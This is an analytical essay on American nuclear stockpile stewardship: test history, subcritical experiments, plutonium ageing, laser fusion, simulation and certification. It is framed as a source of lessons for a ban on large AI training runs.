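# Stockpile stewardship as a substitute for nuclear testing, and its lessons for a ban on AI training runs

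## What did nuclear tests do, and what stopped when they stopped?

Stockpile stewardship is the American programme for maintaining nuclear warheads, and confirming that they still work, without nuclear tests. A nuclear test here means an experiment that releases energy through a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) carried out more than 2,000 of them between 1945 and 1996 and then stopped, but work on warheads continued. The American laboratories X-ray mock implosions, shock plutonium without letting a chain reaction start, aim lasers at capsules of fusion fuel, and run simulations on some of the fastest computers in the world.

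When states ban a dangerous activity, they usually leave a related activity lawful, and it may supply part of what the banned one did. Such a substitute can help the ban last, because the parties lose less by obeying it. It can also defeat the ban's purpose, if it gives the parties whatever the ban was meant to deny them. Both possibilities now arise for artificial intelligence, where some proposals would forbid the largest training runs but allow methods that use less compute. Interpreting the thirty-year nuclear record requires knowing what the tests were for.

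### The two stages of a warhead

A thermonuclear weapon is, roughly, a small nuclear bomb that sets off a larger one. *Preserving the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Under a Comprehensive Test Ban* (Mosher, 1997), a Congressional Budget Office paper, describes the sequence in as much detail as the American government makes public. The first stage, the primary, works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Its core is the pit, a shell of plutonium (or sometimes highly enriched uranium) surrounded by chemical explosives. The explosives crush the pit until it can sustain a chain reaction. American primaries also contain a little deuterium and tritium gas, two heavy forms of hydrogen. In a process called boosting, the gas fuses inside the imploding pit and releases neutrons that split more of the plutonium. X-rays from the primary then compress and heat the second stage, the secondary, whose fuel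 releases energy mainly by fusion, the joining of light nuclei.

Boosting let designers build small, light warheads with less plutonium, but it also made them delicate. If the plutonium ages in a way that changes how it mixes with the boost gas, the primary may release too little energy to ignite the secondary. A weapon meant to yield several hundred kilotons (a kiloton equals a thousand tons of TNT) might then yield less than one kiloton. The Department of Energy therefore worried more about the primary than about any other nuclear component.

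Most of a warhead's parts never needed nuclear tests. According to *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*, a chapter from the National Academies' 2002 study of the test ban, a typical American weapon has about 6,000 parts, and the ban affects only the primary, the secondary and the parts that belong to them. Engineers can still test the fuzes, firing circuits, neutron generators and gas valves as often as they like. The remaining parts are harder to maintain, and Mosher compared the job to keeping a fleet of cars ready for decades without ever turning on an engine.

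### What the tests were for

*United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), the U.S. Department of Energy's official list, records 1,054 tests. These involved 1,149 detonations, because 63 tests used more than one device. By main purpose, 890 detonations were "weapons related", 100 studied the effects of nuclear explosions, 88 were safety experiments, 36 belonged to a programme for peaceful uses, 28 were joint tests with Britain and 7 belonged to a separate research programme, Vela Uniform.

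The large "weapons related" category does not separate trials of new designs from checks on old ones, which is the distinction that matters most here. According to Mosher, scientists rarely used a test to find out how a defect affected a warhead's performance, and the vast majority of tests served to develop new designs or to show that newly made weapons worked. The National Academies similarly concluded that most tests explored or developed new designs, and that only a small fraction of the designs tested underground were identical to a warhead that later entered the stockpile.

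In the last decade of testing, the United States exploded one stockpile weapon a year in a "stockpile confidence" test. The National Academies found that all but two of these weapons were new from the factory, so their tests showed that production had gone well but could reveal nothing about ageing. There were also far too few tests to support statistical conclusions. Confidence in older weapons came instead from the laboratories' routine of withdrawing random samples from the stockpile, taking them apart and examining the pieces.

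During the 1980s, weapons experts argued over whether repairing faults in deployed warheads required nuclear tests. The National Academies judged from the record that almost all the cases cited by advocates of testing either did not need a test or resulted from too little testing during development, and that every observed failure came within three years of a weapon entering service. Tests still supported confidence in warheads. Many tests conducted for other reasons used primaries from the production line, and every later judgement about a warhead relies on the test record of its design. A test also showed all the parts of a nuclear explosion working together, which no laboratory experiment does.

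Effects tests measured what a nuclear explosion does to equipment, such as a warhead that has to fly past the burst of a defensive missile. In the Diamond Sculls test of July 1972, radiation travelled 2,000 feet down a pipe in a Nevada tunnel to chambers 27 feet across, while fast-closing doors held back the debris. Pulsed reactors, electron beams and lasers had started to replace effects tests before 1992, when no ban yet required it, because they cost less, were easier to get time on, and for some effects reproduced the expected threat better than an underground explosion could.

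Safety experiments tested how weapons would behave in accidents. The American standard requires that if the explosive around a primary goes off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. Designers used calculation and testing to show that each primary met this standard, and the result remains valid for that design.

Tests also trained people. Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016), in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, call them "final exams" for the scientists and engineers as much as for the warheads. Victor Reis has a stake in the argument, since he led the team at the Department of Energy that drew up the programme that replaced testing, but the point is hard to dispute. A designer who predicted a yield and then saw the measurement learned quickly whether his judgement was sound.

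Nuclear tests were used mainly to develop new weapons, and when testing stopped, new designs could no longer be certified with the same confidence. During the Cold War, new types usually replaced old ones before the old ones wore out, so nobody had to know how a thirty-year-old plutonium pit behaves. Once the new types stopped coming, the existing weapons had to last for decades, and their ageing became the central technical problem. Stewardship therefore had to do a job that tests had seldom done. The charge that stewardship defeats the purpose of the test ban depends on a separate question, which is whether it can also do some of the work of proving new designs.

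### The halt

Earlier limits on testing had also left substitutes. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but permitted them underground. Mosher estimates that the United States conducted some 800 underground tests in Nevada and the Soviet Union about 500. Radioactive fallout decreased, but weapons development continued. A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, because results from small explosions were expected to be hard to apply to megaton warheads. By most estimates, it did stop the development of weapons above a megaton. How much a ban achieves depends a good deal on how well the permitted activity can replace the forbidden one.

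The last American test, Divider, took place on 23 September 1992. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed it, says nobody had planned it as the last. On 2 October President George H. W. Bush signed a law that imposed a nine-month moratorium, allowed up to 18 more tests for restricted purposes, and ended testing altogether after September 1996. None of the 18 tests took place. President Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993 and again in March 1994. On 11 August 1995 he announced that the United States would support a "zero yield" treaty, forbidding nuclear explosions of any size. Mosher observed that "zero criticality" would describe the American position better. On that reading, plutonium experiments remain lawful as long as they never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The whole programme of subcritical experiments depends on this interpretation.

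The Soviet Union declared a moratorium in 1990. Britain, which tested in Nevada, had to stop when the United States did. France paused in April 1992, resumed in June 1995 and finished in January 1996. China tested until July 1996. The totals below, except the American figure, come from the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*.

| State | Nuclear tests | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 to 1,054 | July 1945 | September 1992 |
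| Soviet Union | 715 | August 1949 | October 1990 |
| France | 210 | 1960 | January 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | October 1952 | November 1991 |
| China | 45 | 1964 | July 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | October 2006 | 2017 |
| India | 3 | May 1974 | May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 | May 1998 |

Counts of American tests differ mostly because of the 24 joint underground tests with Britain. The official total is 1,054 with them and 1,030 without them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) uses the lower figure, and the United Nations has 1,032. Conventions affect other counts too. Our World in Data's *Number of nuclear weapons tests* reproduces a tally that counts Pakistan's five simultaneous explosions of 28 May 1998 as one test and omits the "Vela incident" of 1979, which no government has officially declared a nuclear test despite strong evidence that it was one.

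Nuclear testing had already dwindled before it stopped. The United States, counting joint tests, fired 98 in 1962, 20 in 1984 and 8 in 1991. According to the National Academies, warhead technology had reached a plateau in the 1970s and early 1980s, as the designs the armed services wanted approached physical limits, and the lack of any military requirement for new designs made it easier to stop. The nuclear powers gave up testing when it was worth less to them than ever, which weakens any lesson for a technology that is still improving fast.

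The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) followed in 1996. India blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva negotiating body, which works by consensus. One of India's main objections was that the treaty let the existing nuclear powers continue vigorous research and experiments below the threshold of an explosion as substitutes for testing. Australia took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. It opened for signature on 24 September.

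Thirty years later the treaty has still not entered into force. According to CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for its entry into force, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified by July 2026. All 44 states on a list of holders of nuclear technology must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, and nine ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Over 90 per cent of the monitoring network's 337 facilities are already running, but no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

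Opinions differ on what a signature alone obliges a state to do. The U.S. Department of Energy wrote in 2015 that the treaty was not legally binding because it was unratified. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing*, a comment from Stanford University's centre for international security, CISAC, argues that a signatory must not defeat a treaty's central purpose before it enters into force, and that the United States could not lawfully test without formally withdrawing. Russia's foreign ministry takes a similar view of its own obligations. *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026), from the state outlet Sputnik, quotes the ministry's spokeswoman as saying that Russia is keeping both its moratorium and its obligations as a party, and would respond if another signatory tested. She was responding to President Trump's October 2025 order to prepare for tests, which his energy secretary had soon narrowed to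 experiments without a nuclear explosion.

### The cost of restraint

States gave up four kinds of benefit when they stopped testing nuclear weapons, and the same four categories apply to other bans.

The financial effect of stopping is the easiest to measure. It is what the state saves by ending tests, less what it spends on substitutes. Reis and colleagues report that the planners of stewardship expected to need $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about what the testing programme had required, so their plan offered no saving.

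Confidence is the belief, among a state's leaders and its rivals, that the state's existing weapons are safe and will work. The United States formalizes it through certification, a yearly judgement on each warhead type, with advice on whether a nuclear test is necessary. Tests had done little to monitor old weapons, so stopping them initially reduced confidence less than one might expect, but confidence would have fallen later as the weapons aged.

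Resuming nuclear tests would take people who know how to run one, as well as a test site. In 1993 Clinton told the Department of Energy to maintain the ability to test again, and by 1997 it was planning to be able to do so within three years of a presidential request. The National Academies thought the end of new weapons programmes was a bigger obstacle to recruiting talented people than the end of testing. If that is right, experiments alone cannot fully make up for the loss of skills.

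The remaining part is political support at home, since a government that gives up testing needs the consent of its laboratories, armed forces and legislature. To win that consent, Clinton made American acceptance of the CTBT conditional on a stewardship programme, modern laboratories and a retained ability to test when he sent the treaty to the Senate. He also said that he would be prepared to withdraw if his secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a warhead type that they considered critical.

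A state can reduce one of the four burdens of restraint by accepting more of another. The United States chose to keep spending roughly the old amount in order to lose less confidence, fewer skills and less support. A substitute can therefore reduce the total burden without saving money. Whether the ban still constrains the state depends on what the substitute lets it build, not on the total burden or the spending.

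Compute is the computing power used for AI, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication, so a total in FLOP is the amount of calculation that went into a piece of work, whatever the speed of the machine. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. It roughly corresponds to a nuclear test, since it is the event that a ban would forbid above a stated size. Inference is running a finished model to get answers or work from it, and it also uses compute.

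## How can a bomb's first stage be checked without a nuclear explosion?

A primary starts with a chemical explosion, so physicists can study much of its behavior by firing the explosives around something that cannot produce a nuclear explosion. In a hydrodynamic test, they keep the implosion at full size but replace the plutonium with another metal. In a subcritical experiment, they keep the plutonium but limit its amount and arrangement so that it cannot sustain a chain reaction. Neither test uses a working primary, so the laboratories rely on computer models to connect the two sets of results.

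### Mock implosions

Under the pressure of high explosives, solid metal flows much like a liquid, which is why these tests are called "hydrodynamic". The leading American facility for them is the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility (DARHT) at Los Alamos. Engineers there make a mock pit from a metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction, surround it with explosives and detonate them inside a containment chamber. During the explosion, electron accelerators produce X-ray flashes brief enough to capture the moving metal with little blur, along two lines of sight.

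The resulting pictures show the implosion at full scale, which no plutonium experiment does under the test ban. Designers compare the pictures with what they had calculated. A mismatch may point to a fault in how the object was built, in the model of the materials or in the designer's judgement. According to Reis and colleagues, today's instruments analyse implosions far more precisely than was possible in the years of nuclear testing.

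A hydrodynamic test can thus show whether a given arrangement of explosives and metal implodes evenly and on time. But the surrogate metal does not fully reproduce plutonium's behavior. Solid plutonium takes several crystal forms with different densities, and its dimensions shift with temperature, pressure and impurities. A fresh surrogate also cannot show how decades of radioactive decay affect plutonium. Because nothing fissions, the test cannot directly measure boosting or the energy that a real primary would release.

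### Plutonium under the Nevada desert

When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus. The chain reaction sustains itself if each split causes, on average, at least one more. Below that threshold every chain dies out, and the only explosion is the chemical one. Experimenters at the Nevada National Security Sites (NNSS), the former nuclear test site, choose the configuration and quantities of explosives and plutonium so that no critical mass can form, as NNSS's *Stockpile Stewardship* explains. The explosives then put the plutonium under high pressure while fast instruments record its behaviour.

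*Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025), an article in the Los Alamos laboratory's magazine, describes the site of these experiments, the Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation (PULSE). Known until 2024 as U1a, it lies nearly 1,000 feet underground and has almost two miles of tunnels. Workers drilled its first shafts in 1968 for a nuclear test that the laboratory then cancelled, and a nuclear test called Ledoux took place there in 1990. After the 1992 moratorium, Ron Cosimi, a Los Alamos engineer who had directed nuclear tests, suggested a new use for the tunnels. He says that the early data were less sophisticated than today's but that the work kept the testing capability alive. The experiments therefore reduced two drawbacks of not testing, because they supported confidence in the warheads and preserved some of the skills needed to resume tests.

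At first, the crews fired each experiment in a new alcove and then sealed the alcove with grout. Today they fire it inside a steel vessel and later entomb the vessel at the end of a tunnel, so they can reuse the room. Since 2003, a pair of X-ray machines called Cygnus has taken pictures through the vessel as the plutonium moves. The pictures show how fast the metal travels, how its density changes and how symmetrical the implosion is. Cygnus is one of about ten diagnostic systems in a typical experiment. Together they have several hundred channels of data, and the team spends weeks connecting and checking them (Gibson 2025, *A critical crew*).

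The United States carried out its 34th subcritical experiment on 14 May 2024, having averaged about one a year since the moratorium began. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons complex, says that all 34 met the CTBT's zero-yield standard (NNSA 2024), though this is the agency's account of its own work. NNSS says that the 2024 experiment, the first in a series called Nimble, returned data on more than two hundred channels, including data from a new way of measuring momentum. NNSA wants to reach about three experiments a year by the end of the decade. Los Alamos planned to start another series of five in early 2026, with the first at Cygnus and the other four on a machine still under construction.

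Los Alamos physicist Candace Joggerst, who designs primaries, told Gibson that a subcritical experiment is the only way left to push plutonium as a nuclear detonation would. Her claim is plausible and explains why the laboratories want more of these experiments, but they resemble a detonation only up to the threshold of criticality. Reis and colleagues note that experimenters stay below that threshold by using less fissile material. They never see a full weapon work, and they learn about the later nuclear stages only through calculation. Los Alamos also uses these experiments to evaluate new weapon concepts, which supports part of India's objection to the treaty.

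In 2014 the weapons laboratories concluded that, even within the permitted range, they needed to know more about how plutonium behaves late in an implosion. Two new machines at PULSE are meant to provide this information. The first, ZEUS, will send a burst of neutrons through the plutonium while explosives compress it. Some neutrons will split nuclei, and the resulting gamma rays will show how near the plutonium comes to a self-sustaining reaction. Cygnus, which records shape and density, cannot measure this directly. In October 2025 Los Alamos expected ZEUS to be fully operational "in the next few years".

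The second machine, Scorpius, is a 400-foot accelerator that will take four X-ray images in sequence of the end of an implosion. Engineers have to take it underground in pieces that fit on an elevator. Los Alamos expects it to be working in the early 2030s and intends to use it on full weapon assemblies. These assemblies will resemble a warhead more closely than anything the laboratories have imploded with plutonium since 1992, but they too must remain subcritical, so they cannot be working warheads.

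### Will old plutonium still work?

A pit's lifetime has been the hardest thing for the laboratories to establish with these methods. The United States closed its pit factory at Rocky Flats, Colorado, in 1989, and when stewardship began, plutonium metal had existed for barely fifty years. The laboratories had to either learn enough about how plutonium ages to vouch for the old pits or build replacements without a factory.

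*Plutonium at 150 years* (Heller, 2012), an article from the Livermore laboratory, explains how radioactive decay damages plutonium. A decaying plutonium atom emits an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and becomes a uranium atom, which recoils and knocks thousands of plutonium atoms out of place. On average, each atom in the metal is displaced once every ten years. About 90 per cent of displaced atoms slip back within a fraction of a second, but the rest leave gaps in the crystal, and the trapped helium gathers into bubbles.

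Many experts expected the gaps and the helium to combine into growing holes, an effect called void swelling. This had happened in other irradiated metals, where it can start suddenly after a long quiet period. A pit that swelled this way would change in density and strength and might no longer implode as designed. Void swelling worried the laboratories more than slow decay did because a sound sample today would not guarantee that pits would stay sound over the next decade. A nuclear test would have had the same weakness, since exploding a forty-year-old warhead would show that it worked at that age but give little evidence about whether others would work at sixty.

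To predict how pits will age, Livermore researchers made plutonium that ages faster. They mixed ordinary weapons plutonium, which has a half-life of 24,000 years, with a small amount of plutonium-238, which has a half-life of 87 years. The mixture accumulates radiation damage 16 times as fast. The researchers also kept the samples warmer so that the metal's self-repair would speed up too. They then compared the samples with metal from real pits. If the two matched at ages both had reached, the fast-ageing samples could serve as a guide to ages that no pit had reached.

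By 2006 the laboratories had naturally aged plutonium samples between 15 and 44 years old and artificially aged ones equivalent to 65 years old. They also re-examined old nuclear tests, some of which had used pits of different ages. Neither the samples nor the tests showed a dangerous change. NNSA's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (29 November 2006) reported that most pits in most weapon types would last at least 85 years, which was 25 to 40 years longer than earlier estimates. NNSA added that other factors, including ageing explosives and corrosion, also limited a warhead's life.

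Congress had asked for an outside check, and JASON, a group of independent scientists who have long advised the American government, provided it. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) endorsed the laboratories' method and found that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes above 100 years, longer than the laboratories' headline figure. The laboratories were already planning or making corrections for the other types. Neither kind of sample showed any sign of void swelling, and theory gave good reason to think that it might never occur in this alloy.

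A pit's lifetime in these estimates depends on more than its plutonium. Call the margin *M* the amount by which a primary's expected performance exceeds the least that will set off the secondary, and call *U* the total uncertainty in that comparison. Yearly certification demands that *M* be larger than *U*, so the lifetime *T* ends when the two become equal. Where ageing erodes the margin at a steady, well-known rate *S* and the uncertainty does not grow, the arithmetic is simple:

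*T* = (*M* − *U*) / *S*

With invented numbers, a primary with a margin of 10, an uncertainty of 5 and a yearly loss of 0.05 lasts 100 years. If it starts with a margin of 6, it lasts only 20, although its plutonium ages in the same way. Doubt about the rate *S* shortens the credible lifetime further. Hemley and colleagues therefore treated ageing as secondary to the management of margins. In their equation, a smaller *U* gives the same pit a longer life, so experiments that reduce *U* are useful even when they find nothing wrong.

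Livermore kept observing its samples, and by 2012 the artificially aged ones had reached an equivalent age of 150 years. Their helium bubbles had stopped growing at one or two nanometres across but were still increasing in number. The metal had grown stronger and more brittle with age. Chemist Brandon Chung and his colleagues saw no void swelling, and they expected the metal to expand by only a quarter of one per cent in a century.

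### What the estimate left out

In all these measurements, the laboratories stretched and weighed small samples at rest or under slow loading, while the explosives in a weapon deform the pit violently and extremely fast. Hemley and colleagues wrote that the relevance of the strength data to nuclear performance was "at this time unclear". In 2016, Reis and colleagues still called the lack of complete data on aged plutonium under the conditions that explosives create in a pit the "key caveat". Past nuclear tests cannot fill this gap either. *Nuclear Weapons* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, points out that pits now in the stockpile are older than any that the United States exploded underground.

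The next JASON review, a short letter of November 2019, was less reassuring than the first. NNSA (2020) forwarded it to the Senate and accepted its findings. By then experiments had found changes with age in both naturally and artificially aged samples. JASON saw no impending problem, but it judged that the laboratories had given the subject too little priority for a decade and that their computer codes might not be valid for old pits. It recommended exploring subcritical experiments that compare new and aged pits directly. It also warned against altering the explosives to raise margins without great care, because such a change moves a weapon away from the tested design on which its certification is based. JASON urged the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible".

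Marvin Adams, who took part in the 2019 review and later ran NNSA's weapons programmes, thought the public had read too much into the earlier figures. In Physics Today's *Despite unknowns, NNSA plunges ahead on plutonium pits* (2023), he warned against trusting any "blanket statement" that pits last 85 or 100 years, since designs differ in their margins, and said that nobody had ever seen a 90-year-old pit. Frank von Hippel, a retired Princeton physicist, answered that the bubbles stay tiny and that NNSA could restore margin by supplying more tritium for boosting. Adams replied that the agency had already done this and could do it only once. Several Los Alamos directors have also said that the classified version of the 2006 review was less reassuring than the public one, but outsiders cannot check this.

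Adams is right that a single number for pit lifetime hides large differences between weapons, as the equation above shows. The lifetime therefore has to be calculated separately for each warhead type, though this doesn't make the pits suspect. In 2021 NNSA began a ten-year research plan to do these calculations. By 2024 the oldest naturally aged plutonium available was 65 years old, and artificially aged samples represented 150 years or more of aging.

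JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), the latest independent review, was completed in March after the first five years of that plan. It confirms that some effects of ageing have appeared since 2010, both in plutonium as old as the stockpile and in artificially aged samples. The changes are gradual, and JASON concluded that they "do not call into question present weapons performance". JASON expects updated assessments for each weapon type by the 2030 fiscal year. It is more cautious about forecasts and about statistical analyses of historical data that were not collected to study ageing.

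The most serious weakness JASON describes is that the new machines in Nevada are behind schedule. The delay has forced a change to the research plan for the next five years. JASON wants NNSA to finish Scorpius sooner and to carry out subcritical experiments with the new equipment before fiscal 2030 if possible, and by 2035 at the latest. Until then, the laboratories will have to rely on other experiments and simulation to judge how old plutonium behaves in the last moments of an implosion.

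According to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026), NNSA released the unclassified summary on 7 August 2026 and withheld the full report. Critics of new pit production cited the summary. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), the physicist Dylan Spaulding argued that ageing poses no risk to the existing stockpile and that the new pits are really for new warheads. The summary supports him on the present condition of the pits, but JASON also recommended building the capacity to make pits as insurance against later problems, so the summary does not support the stronger claim that the country can do without a factory.

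## What do fusion lasers and supercomputer codes add?

Mock implosions and subcritical experiments stop before the point at which a warhead would start releasing its nuclear energy, so they cannot show the boost gas fusing inside the pit, X-rays leaving the primary or the secondary igniting. American scientists study those later steps with lasers, which create similar conditions in a speck of fuel, and with computer codes, which calculate the whole sequence. Because the laboratories cannot check a complete calculation against a new nuclear explosion, they also had to agree on how uncertain a calculation can be before they stop vouching for a warhead.

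### Compressing a capsule with light

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at the Livermore laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a hohlraum, a metal cylinder about a centimetre long. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022) describes how this can ignite fusion fuel. The ultraviolet light heats the inside of the cylinder, which gives off X-rays. A peppercorn-sized capsule of deuterium and tritium with a diamond shell hangs in the middle. The X-rays blast away the outside of the shell, and the escaping material works like rocket exhaust, pushing the rest of the shell inward. For an instant the fuel at the centre becomes hot and dense enough to fuse. If those first reactions heat the surrounding fuel enough for the burn to spread, the capsule ignites.

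A shot draws about 300 megajoules (MJ) from the electricity grid to produce about 2 MJ of laser light, of which only about 0.25 MJ reaches the capsule. The laboratory measures success by target gain, the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy delivered to the hohlraum. It counts a shot as ignition when the gain exceeds one.

A warhead's secondary ignites in a similar way. X-rays from the primary fill a heavy casing and compress the fusion stage inside it. In the laboratory, the hohlraum serves as that casing. Physicists can therefore use NIF to study radiation hydrodynamics, the flow of matter under intense X-rays, including the small ripples that grow and mix the shell into the fuel. But NIF's record shot released only about as much energy as two kilograms of TNT, and a 300-kiloton warhead would release roughly 150 million times more. An ignition capsule also contains no plutonium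 or chemical explosive, so physicists cannot use it to test directly whether an old primary will boost.

Many NIF shots measure properties that the codes need, rather than aiming at ignition. These properties include how far a material shrinks under a given pressure and its opacity, meaning how strongly it blocks X-rays. Brunton (2026), who directs NIF, noted in *National Ignition Facility Update* that very few measurements are good enough to check opacity models. Researchers are using a new instrument at NIF to re-examine unexpected opacity results from the Z machine, a pulsed-power facility at Sandia National Laboratories.

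Ignition produces an intense burst of neutrons, so researchers can use NIF for part of the work that effects tests once did. On 1 October 2025, they exposed gram-sized pieces of two pits, sealed inside a double container, to the neutrons from a 3.6 MJ shot (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). One was an old W87-0 pit, and the other was a pit that Los Alamos had newly made for a planned warhead, the W87-1. The researchers then analysed the samples to help judge whether the new warhead would survive a nearby nuclear explosion. The neutrons had the same energy as those from fusion in a real weapon, but the samples were far smaller than the equipment irradiated in large underground chambers during effects tests such as Diamond Sculls. NIF can therefore provide data on materials, but engineers must calculate how a whole warhead would respond.

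### Calculating a whole explosion

A weapons code divides a warhead into many small cells. For each one, it calculates how the material moves, heats up and reacts during a tiny interval of time, passes the results to the neighbouring cells and starts on the next interval. Smaller cells capture finer detail, but halving their width in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and the intervals must usually be halved too, so the calculation takes about sixteen times as much work.

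In 1993 the planners of stewardship estimated that they had ten years to make the fastest computers 10,000 times faster. The new machines would be a million times faster than those designers used for routine work. Reis and colleagues attribute the deadline to the ageing of the weapons and the approaching retirement of the few remaining experts who had worked on underground tests. The rule of thumb then was that computing speed doubles every 18 months, which would have given about a 100-fold gain in ten years. The laboratories needed it to double about every nine months. By the arithmetic in the last paragraph, a 10,000-fold gain allows cells ten times smaller in each direction.

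The laboratories worked with computer makers on massively parallel processing, which splits a problem among thousands of processors working at once. They took turns buying machines, each larger than the last, and the programme reached its goal of 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion operations per second. By 2016 Livermore's Sequoia was running at 17 petaflops, 170 times that speed.

Livermore's current supercomputer, El Capitan, sustains 1.809 exaflops on the standard benchmark, about 18,000 times the original goal. It led the world ranking until June 2026, when LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, entered the list at 2.198 exaflops, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026). El Capitan was still second in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. Scientists now use artificial intelligence to set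 up some of its work. In a recent demonstration, a language model took a designer's hand-drawn sketch of a fusion capsule and a plain-English request, wrote the input for a physics code and ran thousands of simulations of possible shapes.

A faster computer gives a more detailed answer, which may still be wrong. During the testing years, designers adjusted some numbers in their codes until the results matched a nuclear test. An adjusted number can hide an error in the physics, and in that case the code may be wrong for a weapon that differs from the one tested. Modern codes contain fewer adjusted numbers because they calculate more of the physics directly. Designers can also run hundreds of variations to find which gaps in their knowledge matter most.

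The laboratories check the codes in several ways. *Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship* (Jeanloz, 2000) describes how physicists simulate a subcritical experiment before they fire it and then compare the prediction with the measurements. They also simulate old nuclear tests on new computers, using the archived data. Finally, they compare the codes with experiments, such as the implosion of a fusion capsule, that involve the same physical processes in a different shape or over a different span of time.

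Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design nuclear components, still lack the most direct check on their models, which is a test of the full system. Sandia, which engineers most of the non-nuclear parts, can often run such a test. The National Academies noted that the design laboratories cannot do this and must rely heavily on simulation, and recommended that they keep trying different approaches to estimating uncertainty, such as using different codes. But agreement between two codes is weaker evidence than a test, because both may share a mistaken assumption.

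### Weighing margin against uncertainty

The margin and uncertainty that set a limit on a pit's life are also used to assess the rest of the warhead. In 2001 the laboratories began expressing their judgements in a common form called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). As GAO described it in 2006, assessors draw up a "watch list" of the factors most critical to a weapon's performance. For each factor, they estimate how far it is from the point of failure and how wrong that estimate could be.

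Goodwin and Juzaitis, in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, set out the common method when they headed weapons physics and design work at Los Alamos and Livermore. They divide the margin *M* by the uncertainty *U* to get a confidence ratio, which should be well above one:

confidence ratio = *M* / *U*

In an invented example, a secondary needs 6 units of energy and the codes predict that the primary will deliver 10, so the margin is 4. If the prediction could be wrong by 1.5 units and the requirement by 0.5, the uncertainties add up to 2, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2.

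Suppose engineers replace a worn part with one made by a new process. The expected output stays at 10, but nobody has seen the new part in a nuclear test, so the assessors add 1.5 units of uncertainty. The total uncertainty rises to 3.5 and the ratio falls to 1.1. The repaired warhead may work as well as before, but the case for trusting it is much weaker. The laboratory can respond by increasing the margin. If fresh boost gas raises the primary's output to 12, the margin becomes 6 and the ratio 1.7. Experiments on the new part might also cut the added uncertainty from 1.5 to 0.5, which by itself would bring the ratio to 1.6 without any change to the weapon.

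The ratio also depends on how the assessors combine their uncertainties. Adding them assumes that every error could be at its worst at once. If the two errors in the original warhead were independent, a statistician would take the square root of the sum of their squares. That gives an uncertainty of about 1.6 instead of 2, which raises the ratio from 2 to about 2.5. The ratio is therefore meaningful only together with the reasoning behind it. The National Academies noted that QMU does not replace the laboratories' existing assessment methods, and expert judgement remains one of its inputs, along with experiments and old test data.

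Applying the method to the primary of the W88, a submarine missile warhead, led Los Alamos to make two design changes that it expected to add margin. According to the National Academies, the analysis also allowed the laboratory to close a nine-year investigation into a fault.

QMU can include only the uncertainties that assessors have thought of. If they have overlooked a way for the weapon to fail, *U* comes out too small and the ratio looks better than it should.

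### From the yearly letter to the rebuilt warhead

President Clinton required the yearly certification in 1995. *Tickling the Sleeping Dragon's Tail* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2021), a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study, describes the process. Technical experts first assess the safety, reliability and performance of the active stockpile. The secretaries of defence and energy then certify the results to the president, with the agreement of the directors of the three laboratories, the commander of US Strategic Command and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments. In the programme's first two decades every assessment ended with a letter certifying the stockpile, and by 2021 no official had said a test was needed.

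The judgement starts with the weapons that engineers withdraw from the stockpile and take apart. Jeanloz cites an analysis that found faults in about 0.26 per cent of new weapons and 1 per cent of weapons 20 years old. On those figures a warhead would last for centuries, but Jeanloz warns against relying on the trend. Extrapolating from past faults works only if the future resembles the past, and slow changes can add up until a part fails suddenly. The laboratories therefore also study how each material ages.

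Some faults are harmless. The high explosive in American warheads improved with age on key measures of performance. Corrosion is a bigger problem. Plastics and other materials that contain hydrogen can release it inside the sealed casing, where it corrodes metals such as uranium. Engineers can tolerate some of this and add compounds that absorb the gas, but in extreme cases they have had to remake the components.

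In a life-extension programme, engineers refurbish a whole warhead type and modernise parts of it, including its electronics, so that it can serve another 20 to 30 years. By 2016 they had finished the W87, a land-based missile warhead, and more than half of the W76-1 warheads, which submarines carry. A third programme was developing the B61-12, a bomb meant to replace four earlier versions. Plutonium research bears directly on these programmes, because a laboratory that trusts an old pit can rebuild the weapon around it.

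Life extension is also now the main target of the programme's critics. John Hopkins, a former head of nuclear testing at Los Alamos, and a co-author argued in an article discussed by Frankel and colleagues that the rebuilt weapons now differ too much from the tested originals for full confidence. They said that ageing, remade components and other small changes each add uncertainty, and together could cause a failure that stewardship would not detect. Defenders reply that above-ground experiments can check almost all the modifications, and that the parts only a nuclear test could check have changed little or not at all.

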